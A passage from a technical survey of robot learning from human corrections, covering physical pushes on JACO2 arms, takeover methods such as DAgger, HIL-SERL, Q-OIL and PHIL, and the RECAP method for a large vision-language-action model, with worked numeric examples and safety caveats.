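To reduce this unintended learning, Losey and colleagues assume that each correction is about a single feature. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed the most. In the example, "low" still gains 0.2 and "tilt" gains nothing. The person can correct a different feature a moment later, so the rule doesn't restrict what they can teach over the whole task.

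In a test of the rule, a simulated person wanted a cup lower but tended to pull it towards their own body by accident. This person had to correct the robot during 5.24 time steps on average with the original rule and 3.56 with the one-feature rule. When the simulated person made perfect corrections, the two rules gave the same result.

The assumption fails if the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If lowering the arm by a few centimetres raises "low" by 0.1 while an accidental twist of the wrist raises "tilt" by 0.3, the robot learns only from the twist. If a push is meant to bring the mug both lower and further from the person, the robot learns only one of the two changes. Which change counts as the largest also depends on how the engineer scaled the features. Losey and colleagues scaled theirs to be equally sensitive, which is easier with two or three features than with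 twenty.

### Two studies with a JACO2 arm

Losey and colleagues tested whether learning from pushes helps by asking ten people to correct a JACO2, a seven-joint arm made by Kinova. All ten had technical backgrounds, but none had used the robot before. In each task, the arm carried a cup for 15 seconds and started with one mistake: it tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. Participants saw the desired motion beforehand and had to produce it with as little pushing as possible. They did each task twice with the learning robot and twice with one that only ran impedance control.

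Participants used significantly less force and spent less time pushing with the learning robot than with impedance control, and the cup's motion came closer to the desired one. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for impedance control, and its collaboration at 4.8, compared with 1.8.

Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable. One said that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode" and then do the task correctly. Scoring plans by a weighted sum of features can produce this kind of jump. Suppose a detour around the laptop loses 0.1 on a "short path" feature with a weight of 1, and gains 0.4 on distance from the laptop. The detour is the better plan only if the laptop weight exceeds 0.25. If that weight starts at 0 and each push adds 0.2, the first push has no visible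 effect, and the second makes the arm switch routes while the person is still pushing it.

The study shows that a robot can learn usefully from pushes within seconds. But the test was favourable: the researchers had chosen the feature that needed correcting in each task, the robot could change only that feature's weight, and the comparison robot could not learn.

In a second study, 12 people tested the one-feature rule against the original, again with a JACO2 carrying a cup. Only the height was wrong in one task, while both the height and the cup's angle were wrong in the other. The researchers told participants which rule the robot was using, but not how to teach it.

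| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between learned and true weights | No significant difference | One-feature rule better |
| Cup angle on the path the robot finally learned | One-feature rule better | One-feature rule better |
| Height on that path | Original rule better | One-feature rule better |
| Changes to weights in the wrong direction | Fewer with the one-feature rule | Fewer with the one-feature rule |
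| Time and force spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The rule therefore helped more when two things were wrong, although it assumes that people correct one thing at a time. They can do this by fixing the angle and then the height. It's less clear why the rule made the robot worse at learning the height when only the height was wrong. Some pushes may have changed the cup's angle more than its height, in which case the robot learned nothing about height from them.

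Participants thought the one-feature robot was better at learning what they intended and needed less undoing, but they didn't feel significantly more successful at teaching it. They knew which rule was in use, so their expectations may have influenced these ratings. The path the arm followed during the task was about equally good overall under both rules.

In both studies, people taught the robot during the task, and the robot needed no trial-and-error practice because it planned each new path from a model of its own motion. Teaching by pushing therefore takes very little human time or robot experience, provided an engineer has already supplied the right features.

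### Pushes that only make sense together

Both update rules treat every push as a separate piece of evidence. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes a task where this goes wrong. Two robot arms carry a full bag of groceries towards a wet part of the table. A person wants to redirect them without crushing the bag, but can push only one arm at a time, so the first push squeezes or stretches the bag and the second restores its shape. A robot that learns from the first push alone infers that the bag's shape doesn't matter.

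Waiting for the finished path doesn't solve the problem, because it still contains the stretch during which the bag was out of shape. It also means that the robot learns nothing until the task is over. Li and colleagues instead score the whole sequence of K corrections so far:

evidence = Σ dᴷ⁻ⁱ · R(path after correction i) − γ · Σ (size of correction i)²

R is the reward of a path under the weights the robot is considering, d reduces the influence of older corrections, and γ sets how much people dislike effort. The robot compares this score with the highest one that any sequence of K corrections could have reached under the same weights:

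P(corrections) ≈ exp(evidence) / exp(highest possible evidence)

Suppose the person's pushes score 7 if the bag matters, and the best possible sequence would score 7.5. If the bag doesn't matter, the same pushes score 9, but the person could have scored 11 by ignoring the bag. The two probabilities are proportional to exp(−0.5) = 0.61 and exp(−2) = 0.14, so the robot concludes that the bag probably matters. The squeeze is weak evidence against this because even a person who cared about the bag could not have avoided it.

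Nine people tested this on two Franka Emika Panda arms, with five attempts each. The robot had to identify the right reward among three candidates. It succeeded in 82% of attempts when it considered the sequence of pushes, in 53% when it used only the final path, and in 31% when it treated the pushes as independent, which is no better than random guessing (33%). In a simpler web-based task with only one robot, the final path was about as informative as the sequence.

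The drawback is that the program has to search for the best sequence under each candidate reward before the task begins. This is practical for three candidates but much harder for a continuous range of weights.

### Explaining a push, and noticing when it comes

The person can tell the robot which feature a push was about, so it doesn't have to guess. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines pushes with spoken or written remarks. One language model identifies the features that a remark refers to. Another suggests how their weights should change and how confident the robot should be in that suggestion.

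The marks determine how far each weight can move. If someone presses the mug down and says "keep it lower", the "low" feature keeps a step size of about 0.5, while the step size for "tilt" might shrink to 0.005. The push then moves the two weights by about 0.2 and 0.0005, before the robot adds the language model's suggestion. This has almost the same effect as the one-feature rule, but it would still work if the mug tilted more than it dropped. A remark can also name two features.

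A vague remark such as "stay away!" changes the weights less, and the robot relies more on the push. In simulated driving and manipulation, Abi Nader and colleagues report over 70% less error in the learned reward than with pushes alone or simpler combinations of pushes and language. Participants in their user studies also found the system easier to understand and preferred the behaviour it learned. In the driving study, participants corrected the car with a gaming steering wheel, which is much simpler than moving a seven-jointed arm.

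The 2017 update also ignores the information in when someone intervenes. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, used 876 corrections from 120 people, who paused a robot and then gave it a better path. From each correction, the program constructed two kinds of comparison, ranking the corrected path above the one it replaced and earlier moments above those shortly before the pause. A variant allowed for behaviour that improved up to some point and then deteriorated.

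Comparisons between the two paths were particularly useful for inferring the person's goal, while those from before the pause were better for predicting when someone would intervene. Using both kinds of comparison worked well for both tasks, even for people whose corrections were not in the training data. However, a person may pause the robot because something has just changed, such as a child reaching for the mug. The program would then learn to rate the seconds before the change lower, even though nothing was wrong with them.

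### Learning without a list of features

None of these methods helps if the relevant feature is missing. As with comparisons, a robot without a laptop feature must attribute a push away from the laptop to its other features, and may learn the wrong weights for them. Adding language doesn't fix this, because QuickLAP also chooses among features an engineer supplied.

Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, replace the weighted sum with a neural network that learns the reward directly from the positions of the robot and the objects. They turn all three kinds of teaching into comparisons:

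- A demonstration should score higher than slightly altered versions of itself.
- A corrected piece of path should score higher than the piece it replaced, and higher than altered versions of the correction.
- In a comparison, the path the person prefers should score higher than the other.

The program makes the altered versions by bending the path with random forces, so a single correction gives many training examples. It fits three networks with the loss from Christiano and colleagues' method and averages their rewards. Then it computes a good path directly instead of learning a policy by reinforcement learning, which would require the arm to try bad paths next to a person.

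In simulations with six teaching inputs in total, two of each kind worked significantly better than six of one kind or three each of two kinds. The learned reward also did about as well as Jeon and colleagues' approach, which started with all the right features. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone, partly because the robot updated its reward after each correction but received all the demonstrations at once.

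Mehta and Losey then compared their network with two feature-based methods, using simulated teachers and a real UR10 arm. One method only reweights known features, as the 2017 update does. The other, FERL, can learn missing features, but needs ten extra demonstrations for each. All methods received one task demonstration and 19 corrections. The network also received any available features as additional inputs.

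| Features available at the start | Stay close to the table | Avoid the laptop | Keep the cup upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | About the same as both | Same as reweighting, worse than FERL | Worse than both |
| Only distance to the goal | Same as reweighting, better than FERL | Better than both | Better than both |
| None | Better than both | Better than both | Better than both |

A correct list of features is therefore still useful, because it specifies in advance what the robot should pay attention to, but an incomplete list can be worse than none. In another test, 500 simulated people taught the robot with one demonstration and ten comparisons. DemPref, the weighted-sum method from an earlier section, did best when it had all three features. When one was missing, it performed worse as it received more comparisons, because it fit every answer using only the two features it had.

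Mehta and Losey also tested their method with 15 people and a Franka Emika arm. Five people taught each of three tasks: keeping a cup close to the table, staying away from the person, and scooping and pouring. Each person used Mehta and Losey's method and three alternatives. With two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons, the network learned better paths than two of the alternatives in every task. It clearly beat the third, a form of behaviour cloning, only at staying away from the person.

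Teaching took about ten minutes from the first demonstration to the finished behaviour. Participants rated the robot as a better learner with this method than with any other, but they found it no easier to give feedback and did not significantly prefer the method to behaviour cloning. Users in the JACO2 study pushed the arm for only a few seconds, so a designer who knows the right features can save the user a lot of work.

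Learning from the altered versions also depends on how well the person can move the arm. Treating a correction as better than everything near it makes sense if the person placed the arm carefully. If they stopped short because they couldn't reach farther, the robot would wrongly learn that the better paths just beyond their reach are worse. Mehta and Losey suggest that asking the person to compare paths could reveal this bias, because a person can judge a path across the whole table without being able to reach across it.

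### What a compliant arm can and cannot prevent

All the JACO2 experiments relied on impedance control to keep contact gentle. In simplified form, the arm applies

force = K × (planned position − actual position) + B × (planned speed − actual speed)

K is the stiffness of the imaginary spring, and B is a damping term that reduces bouncing. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, someone who holds the arm 10 cm from its planned position feels a pull of 10 newtons, about the weight of a one-litre bottle of water. At 1,000 newtons per metre, the pull would be 100 newtons. A softer arm is easier to push aside but follows its path less accurately.

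The pull can grow if a person blocks the arm while the planned position keeps moving. At 10 cm per second, the gap reaches 30 cm after three seconds, and the spring pulls with 30 newtons. Losey and colleagues could have removed this pull by starting each new plan from wherever the person had moved the arm. They kept it because it lets people feel where the robot is planned to go, and therefore whether they need to push further. Other controllers stop on contact or move in the direction of the force, which may be safer but gives the person less information.

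Compliance also does little to soften the first impact, which depends on the arm's speed and mass, and coffee can still spill from a mug that someone knocks. The update does not distinguish a correction from an accident. If someone stumbles against the arm and pushes it towards another person, a robot that treats every force as intentional will reduce the weight on keeping its distance from people.

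After the person lets go, the arm's motion depends on the learned reward, which may still be wrong. Mehta and Losey say designers can have the path planner limit the arm's speed or where it may go. Without such limits, they cannot guarantee that the robot will learn behaviour that is safe around people.

Pushing also requires the teacher to stand within reach of an arm that is doing something wrong. That may be acceptable for a light arm carrying a cup, but pushing would be a bad way to correct a heavy industrial robot or one holding a knife.

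## Taking over the controls during training: from DAgger to HIL-SERL

Pushing a robot's arm can change its route, but some tasks need a person to steer the robot through the difficult part. In a *takeover*, the person's commands temporarily replace the robot's own, usually through a remote device. The recording resembles a demonstration, except that it starts from a situation the robot's own actions led to. This matters because demonstrations rarely include such situations.

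### Why small errors grow

When a policy copies demonstrations, its errors can compound once it leaves familiar situations, which was one argument for play data. The number of mistakes can then grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose the policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations. In the worst case, it makes one at every step after that. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is at most εt. Adding this up over T steps gives roughly

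expected mistakes ≤ ε · T² / 2

With ε = 0.001, a ten-second task at ten actions per second produces about 5 mistakes on average in this worst case. A twenty-second task produces about 19, almost four times as many. If the policy had also learned what to do after a mistake, its error rate would stay at ε, and the expected totals would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

In 2011, Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell proposed collecting the missing examples with DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

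1. Train a policy on demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask an expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the old data, train again and repeat.

In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) credit this kind of interactive learning with reducing the growth of errors from quadratic to linear. This requires the policy to imitate the expert about as well in the new situations as in the old ones, and its mistakes must be repairable. For example, more demonstrations can help a robot steady a tilted mug, but they can't help it reverse a spill.

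### Who decides on a takeover

In the original DAgger, the expert can specify the right action while the robot does something else. This is awkward with a physical arm because people steer by watching the effect of each movement, and here they can't see the effect of the action they specify. The arm may also be heading for a collision.

HG-DAgger (2019) lets the person take control whenever they think the robot needs help. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this reduces the expert's work and collects corrections where they matter most. But someone has to watch the robot all the time. According to *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), ThriftyDAgger instead bases the decision to hand over control on novelty, meaning that the situation is unlike the training data, and risk, meaning that the robot is likely to fail from there.

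An automatic estimate saves human attention, but it catches only the kinds of failure it measures. If success means that the mug reaches the table, the estimate won't rate a familiar route over the laptop as novel or risky.

DAgger and HG-DAgger both train the policy to copy the expert's actions, so the policy learns to be clumsy if the corrections are. Reinforcement learning can use the same takeovers without copying them.

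### How HIL-SERL uses a takeover

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HIL-SERL, a system that trains a separate policy for each task directly on physical robots. A person watches the training and can take over with a SpaceMouse, a small knob that they push and twist to move the arm.

The reward comes from a *success detector*, a network that classifies whether camera images show the completed task. To train it, an operator steers the robot and collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. The reward is 1 if the detector outputs success and 0 otherwise, apart from a small penalty for using the gripper in grasping tasks.

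Luo and colleagues report that the detectors generally classify over 95% of test examples correctly. As with other learned rewards, a policy can still exploit a detector if it finds just one kind of failure that looks like success, so the researchers collect extra examples when they notice errors. Like a person comparing clips, the detector also can't judge what the images don't show, such as how hard the robot pressed.

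Next, the operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and practice begins. The program keeps its experience in two stores:

| Experience | Demonstration store | Practice store |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations recorded in advance | Yes | No |
| Steps a person controls during a takeover | Yes | Yes |
| Steps the policy controls | No | Yes |

Every training batch draws equally from the two stores, which gives human actions far more influence than their share of the data would. In one task, inserting a memory (RAM) module into a computer's motherboard, 20 demonstrations of at most 100 steps each provide no more than 2,000 steps, while the robot's practice comes to 32,000. If nobody ever took over, the learner would see each demonstration step at least 16 times as often as each practice step.

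The learning algorithm is off-policy, like PEBBLE's, so it can learn from steps the policy would not have chosen. It trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), the expected total reward after an action. Each estimate moves towards

target = reward + γ · Q(next situation, the policy's next action)

The algorithm then adjusts the policy to favour actions with higher Q, with a bonus for varied behaviour. In the memory task, γ is 0.97, so each extra step reduces the value of success by 3%. At ten steps per second, success after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23 at the start, compared with 0.08 for success after 8.3 seconds. A takeover can therefore show the policy a way to succeed, but training still favours faster ways.

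How people take over also affects learning. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the robot explore. They warn against repeatedly using long takeovers to steer the robot to success, especially early in training, because this makes the Q estimates too high and training unstable.

### Results on physical robots

The tasks included assembling parts of a motherboard and an IKEA shelf, fitting a car dashboard with two arms, and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. Luo and colleagues tested each policy 100 times and compared it with HG-DAgger, which received the same number of attempts and a comparable number of takeovers. These are six of the tasks:

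| Task | Training | HG-DAgger success | HIL-SERL success | HG-DAgger time per attempt | HIL-SERL time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory module | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Mount the shelf's top panel | 1 h | 35% | 100% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
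| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |

HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 tests on each of the 12 individual tasks. Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours, except for the timing belt. The reported average success rate for imitation learning was 49.7%, but this includes two tasks, whipping the Jenga block and flipping an object in a pan, where takeovers were impractical and the imitation policies were trained only on demonstrations. HG-DAgger averaged 54.2% on the other ten tasks.

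HIL-SERL and HG-DAgger used the same amount of human data, but HIL-SERL also had the success detector and learned from the robot's own attempts. HG-DAgger copies what people do, so it cannot learn from a failed attempt in which nobody intervened. The results therefore show how much more a robot can learn from the same amount of human help if it also practises with a reward.

Luo and colleagues tested the value of takeovers on three tasks. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations but no takeovers, it succeeded 48% of the time at inserting the memory module, 0% at fitting the dashboard and 100% at flipping the object. Takeovers were therefore essential for the two precise assembly tasks but unnecessary for the flip.

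Other groups have had less success with HIL-SERL. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) repeated the memory task five times with different random seeds and measured an average success rate of 88%. Mo and colleagues got 98% for pressing a bell, but only 36% for pushing a ball and 16% for moving a sandbag. In Teegavarapu and colleagues' tests, HIL-SERL often failed to learn at all within the allotted practice, but their physical robots practised for at most 10,000 steps, less than a third of what the memory task had used in the original study. All three groups were comparing HIL-SERL with their own methods, which they may have tuned more carefully. Still, the perfect scores probably depend on the task, the amount of practice and the skill of the operator.

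The original tests also varied the starting conditions only slightly. In the memory task, the starting position changed by 4 cm and the angle by 6 degrees. The robot could recover when researchers moved the motherboard or forced its gripper open, but they didn't test it in unstructured surroundings. Each new task needs training from scratch, with someone present for most or all of it. One or two hours of training is very little for reinforcement learning, but it takes more of a person's time than the roughly 15 minutes of questions in the DemPref study.

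### Are takeovers good advice?

Teegavarapu and colleagues studied when people take over and how well they steer. Eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised HIL-SERL on three simulated tasks. They controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps. To judge those steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its estimates of how quickly the robot could reach the goal.

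By this standard, the person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The researchers also divided the number of steps left to the goal after an action by the number left after the reference policy's action. This ratio averaged 1.91 for demonstrations and 3.16 for takeovers. About 30% of takeovers left the robot further from the goal than before.

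People probably did better than these numbers suggest. The reference estimates count only progress towards success, so a person who backs the gripper away from an obstacle loses points. The estimates may also be unreliable in situations the reference policy rarely visited. Some people preferred another route, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. The participants also had to judge depth from two camera views on a screen, which makes precise steering harder. But an algorithm that treats every takeover as correct would still learn many poor actions.

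The study also found that people rarely respond to a single bad action. They wait until the robot has stopped making progress. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated supervisor that tends to intervene when

V(now) − V(k steps ago) < δ

V is the estimated value of a situation, and δ is the smallest improvement the supervisor considers acceptable. On data not used to tune it, this model identified 61% of the steps at which people intervened, compared with 45% for a model based on individual bad actions. But only 17.5% of the steps it flagged were real interventions, so much of people's timing remains unexplained.

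The choice of simulated supervisor affects which learning method looks best. With the progress-based supervisor, six methods ranked in the same order as they did with four real people. The supervisor that reacts to bad actions made HG-DAgger look too good. Six methods are too few to show that the progress-based supervisor always works, but the result is another reason to be careful with simulated supervisors.

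### Using imperfect takeovers

Teegavarapu and colleagues' own method, Q-OIL, treats a takeover as a hint about where to explore. Each step under human control earns a small bonus, which makes the policy more likely to try similar actions. But Q-learning passes rewards back to earlier steps. Suppose the robot carries a mug towards a laptop and a person steers it away, which earns a bonus of 0.1. With γ = 0.97, the step before the takeover would gain 0.097, and the robot would learn to approach the laptop because doing so leads to the bonus.

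Q-OIL prevents this with two sets of estimates. One contains only the task reward. The other adds the bonus for the current step but takes the value of all later steps from the first:

target with bonus = reward + bonus + γ · Q without bonus(next situation, next action)

The policy uses the estimates that include the bonus, so it favours the human action but gets no credit for provoking an intervention. On three tasks with a physical arm, Teegavarapu and colleagues report success rates 10 to 50% higher than other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. Only one person supervised these runs.

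Mo and colleagues' OHP-RL treats a takeover as a comparison. When the person overrides the robot, the program stores the person's action and the one the policy had proposed. Training then moves the policy towards the former and away from the latter:

preference loss = w · (distance to person's action − distance to rejected action)

The weight w depends on the situation. Where people have taken over, its target is

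w = 1 / (1 + exp(−[Q(person's action) − Q(policy's current action)]))

The weight w is 0.5 when the two actions seem equally good, 0.62 when the person's action seems better by 0.5, and 0.38 when the policy's seems better by 0.5. Elsewhere, training pushes w towards 0. A good correction therefore has more influence than a poor one, and each correction matters less as the policy improves.

| Success without human help | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SILRI | OHP-RL |
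|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a bell | 64% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball | 26% | 36% | 46% | 70% |
| Move a sandbag | 12% | 16% | 66% | 68% |

SILRI combines reinforcement learning with imitation of the takeovers. It did almost as well as OHP-RL on the sandbag but relied more on precise corrections. When the operator only moved the robot out of unsafe areas instead of back to a good path, SILRI's success fell from 66% to 30% and OHP-RL's from 68% to 52%. In the bell task, OHP-RL's success fell from 100% to 34% when it learned from takeover preferences without the task reward.

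### Intervening before the error

If people usually wait until the robot is stuck, their corrections mostly show how to recover. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents PHIL, a system that helps the operator intervene earlier. A headset displays the gripper's predicted path for the next 1.5 seconds over the real workspace and updates it every half second.

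While the operator steers, the policy keeps predicting what it would have done. PHIL pairs each rejected prediction with the movement that followed instead, and trains the policy to prefer that movement. It uses the two-option noisy-choice formula, with the policy's imitation error in place of a negative reward.

With five episodes of corrections per condition, PHIL raised average success on four physical tasks to 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. It also improved a large pre-trained model, a kind of policy the next section covers.

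PHIL differs from HG-DAgger in both the timing of corrections and how it learns from them, so Jiang and colleagues tested the two changes separately:

| Task | Imitation, ordinary takeovers | Imitation, early takeovers | Preferences, ordinary takeovers | Preferences, early takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a banana | 56% | 56% | 48% | 56% |
| Fold a towel | 48% | 40% | 36% | 68% |
| Put a carrot in a pot | 24% | 28% | 24% | 52% |
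| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% | 36% | 16% | 40% |

The preview alone gave no consistent benefit when the robot only imitated the corrections. Early takeovers helped more when the policy also learned what to avoid. But mixing early and ordinary takeovers changed the ranking. Imitation then reached 60%, 52%, 36% and 60% on the four tasks, while PHIL fell to between 0% and 20%. Each figure comes from only 25 attempts, so small differences mean little, but PHIL's drop with mixed data is too large to ignore. Normal use would produce such a mixture, because an operator will sometimes miss an error in the preview and have to correct it late.

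Policies trained on early takeovers also made about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements. This count covers only successful attempts, so it doesn't show whether these policies recover as well when something does go wrong.

Another way to save human effort is to let a program intervene. Lin and colleagues' UniIntervene++ adds to HIL-SERL a learned supervisor that can leave the policy in control, guide the arm back towards a demonstrated path, or run a program of ready-made movements planned from the estimated positions of objects. At regular intervals, the supervisor withholds help to check how well the policy does alone. On five physical tasks, average success was 89.7%, against 83.7% for HIL-SERL, and the human intervention rate fell from 54.0% to 0.8%. Part of this saving comes from engineering, because someone has to supply the ready-made movements. A person must also still handle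 emergency takeovers, and the intervention rate doesn't measure how long that person has to pay attention.

### Guiding by hand or by remote device

Some takeovers may be clumsy because of the device, so Johannsmeier and Narang let the operator move the arm directly. The program records the movement as a series of actions for the policy to learn from, whereas the corrections in the previous section changed the weights of features.

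A person can easily move an arm faster or more abruptly than the policy can. PAKT avoids such unusable examples with *admittance control*, which converts the measured force into motion:

acceleration = (force − damping × speed) / virtual mass

The controller then applies the same limits on speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) as when the policy is in control.

Johannsmeier and Narang tested PAKT on four insertion tasks. The complete system needed 62% to 86% fewer interventions than HIL-SERL, but it also had a better motor controller. When both conditions used that controller, guiding the robot by hand still needed 34% to 64% fewer interventions than using the SpaceMouse. Final success and speed were similar, so the benefit was a reduction in human work rather than a better policy.

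One trained operator provided all the corrections and knew which method was in use. Only the memory task had repeated training runs. Johannsmeier and Narang also cite a 20-person study of ordinary robot programming in which a gamepad took longer than hand guidance but produced shorter paths and lower forces. The best device for a takeover may therefore depend on the person and the task.

### Harm during training and after it

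Takeovers give a person much more control over safety during training than comparing clips or pressing a criticism button, because the operator can stop a dangerous movement and choose a safe one. But the operator still has to notice the danger in time, and people who wait for progress to stall may step in too late to prevent a collision. PHIL's preview could help because it shows a movement before it starts, although Jiang and colleagues measured task success, not accidents.

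The motor controller has to limit the damage in the meantime. Johannsmeier and Narang tested this by driving an arm against a hard surface and stopping it when the force exceeded 10 newtons. Because the program checked the force only ten times a second, the peak reached 22.5 newtons with their controller and 28.2 with HIL-SERL's. They don't guarantee a maximum force. During hand guidance, their system can't distinguish the operator's push from contact with an object.

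The finished policy runs without a human supervisor, and takeovers during training may keep the consequences of its mistakes out of the data. Suppose the arm moves towards someone's hand, and the operator takes over just before contact and completes the task. The recording contains the dangerous approach and a success, but no collision. HIL-SERL may well overestimate the value of the action the policy would have taken next, because the closest evidence it has is a rescue that earned the full reward.

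An earlier method, RLIF, reduces this problem by giving a negative reward when a person takes over. However, if people also intervene because the robot is slow, the policy can't learn from the penalty which movements are dangerous. OHP-RL stores the rejected action, which is more specific than a penalty. In the bell task, the operator corrected the arm when it strayed from the safe vertical approach. Policies trained without these preferences often moved sideways near the bell, while OHP-RL learned to approach from above. This result is encouraging, but it covers only a danger that an operator saw and corrected during training.

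A high success rate doesn't establish that a policy is safe either. Like TACO-RL's reward, HIL-SERL's ignores the route, and discounting favours shortcuts such as carrying the mug over the laptop. Discounting also makes HIL-SERL's policies faster than those trained by imitation, so the arm hits harder if someone reaches into its path.

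## Corrections and practice for a large pre-trained model: π*0.6

HIL-SERL starts each new task almost from nothing, whereas a vision-language-action model, the kind that controlled the robot in *PlayWorld*, has already been trained on a large amount of data. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the company Physical Intelligence trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and many kinds of robot, as well as on images and text from the web. When asked for an espresso, the model first generates a short description of the next step, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then the joint angles and gripper commands for that step, at 50 per second.

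According to Physical Intelligence's post *π\*0.6* (2025), demonstrations alone can easily get a robot to succeed half the time, but rarely every time. Small errors compound, as in the previous section. Demonstrations also limit speed. In the simplest laundry task, good demonstrations produced a policy that usually succeeded but was slow.

An operator can take over to correct obvious mistakes, but can't do much about a movement that is only slightly slow. The robot can learn to move faster from its own attempts, since some are faster than others. But a policy that copied every attempt would also repeat the mistakes, so the program needs a way to tell good actions from bad ones.

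### The steps of RECAP

Amin and colleagues' method is called RECAP, short for "RL with Experience and Corrections via Advantage-conditioned Policies", where RL stands for reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. **Pre-training.** A *value function*, a separate network, learns from the demonstrations of all tasks to predict how much longer a task will take. The program uses its predictions to label each recorded action as better or worse than expected, and trains the policy on the actions together with their labels.
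2. **Demonstrations.** People demonstrate the target task. The program labels all their actions positive and fine-tunes the policy on them.
3. **Attempts.** The robot tries the task, and a person records whether each attempt succeeded. During some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot makes a mistake.
4. **Value function.** The program retrains the value function on all the data for this task.
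5. **Policy.** The program labels the actions again with the new value function and retrains the policy.

The last three steps can be repeated. Each round starts again from the pre-trained networks, because Amin and colleagues found that this keeps the policy from drifting.

Every task uses the same reward, which is −1 for each step, 0 at the end of a successful attempt and a large negative number at the end of a failed one. The robot takes 50 steps per second, so if it were certain to succeed in 30 seconds, the value V (the expected total reward) would be about −1,500.

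The label depends on the advantage, which RECAP calculates over the next 50 steps:

advantage = reward over 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now)

If the robot makes the expected progress, V rises by 50 in that second, the reward is −50, and the advantage is zero. An action gets a positive label if its advantage exceeds a threshold. Amin and colleagues generally set the threshold so that about 40% of the robot's own data was labeled positive. For T-shirts and shorts, where the policy was reliable but slow, they set it so that only about 10% was.

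### One failed attempt

Physical Intelligence gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's portafilter, the metal basket with a handle that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle. It then struggles to insert it. Suppose an expert takes over and fixes this, but the robot later knocks over the cup and the attempt fails. With invented values, a threshold of 0 and a penalty of 10,000 for failure, seven separate seconds of this attempt might look like this:

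| What happens | V before | V after | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The robot reaches for the portafilter | −4,000 | −3,920 | +30 | Positive |
| It grips the handle at the wrong angle | −3,900 | −4,600 | −750 | Negative |
| It pushes against the machine without progress | −4,700 | −4,700 | −50 | Negative |
| The expert takes over and hesitates | −4,700 | −4,700 | −50 | Positive |
| The expert grips the handle correctly | −4,700 | −3,500 | +1,150 | Positive |
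| The robot moves the cup a little slowly | −3,200 | −3,160 | −10 | Negative |
| It knocks the cup over | −3,000 | Attempt over | −7,049 | Negative |

The bad grip gets a negative label even though the trouble it causes comes later, and the robot's good reach keeps its positive label even though the attempt fails. The expert's hesitation achieves no more than the robot's pushing, but it gets a positive label because RECAP labels all corrections positive, whatever their advantage.

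In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that this rule is limited because operators don't always act well and a takeover can disrupt the task. They chose it so that the policy would treat corrections as good examples, as in DAgger.

The other labels are only as good as the value function. It has to learn from many attempts that a grip at this angle usually leads to trouble. If it memorised this attempt instead, it would predict the failure from the start. V would then rise by exactly 50 every second until the end, and the advantage would be zero for both the good reach and the bad grip.

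*SimPT* (2026) identifies this kind of overfitting as a weakness of RECAP, because RECAP labels the same recordings it used to train the value function. *SimPT* instead splits the recordings into five parts, labels each part with a value function trained on the other four, and smooths out rapid fluctuations in the predictions. On a real robot that had to insert a network cable, these changes raised the number of successes from 18 to 24 out of 25.

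### Asking the policy for better actions

In *advantage conditioning*, the policy receives the label as extra text, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and learns to predict the action that goes with it. When the robot works on its own, the program always supplies the positive label. The robot doesn't need the value function then, so the method doesn't slow it down.

Suppose 100 recordings show the robot gripping the portafilter, 30 of them at a good angle and 70 at a bad one. A policy that imitates them all will grip it well 30% of the time. If 27 of the good grips and 3 of the bad ones have positive labels, a policy given the positive label will grip it well 90% of the time. The policy therefore grips well much more often than the recordings it learned from, even though three bad grips were labeled positive.

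The program can push this further at the cost of more computation. During training, it leaves out the label 30% of the time, so the policy also learns how the robot acts on average. The program can then exaggerate the difference between the two:

new probability ∝ average probability × (probability with positive label / average probability)^β

With β = 1, this gives the 90% from the example, and with β = 2 it gives over 99%. But Amin and colleagues found that a high β can make the motions too aggressive, so they mainly relied on the threshold and used β between 1.5 and 2.5 where it helped.

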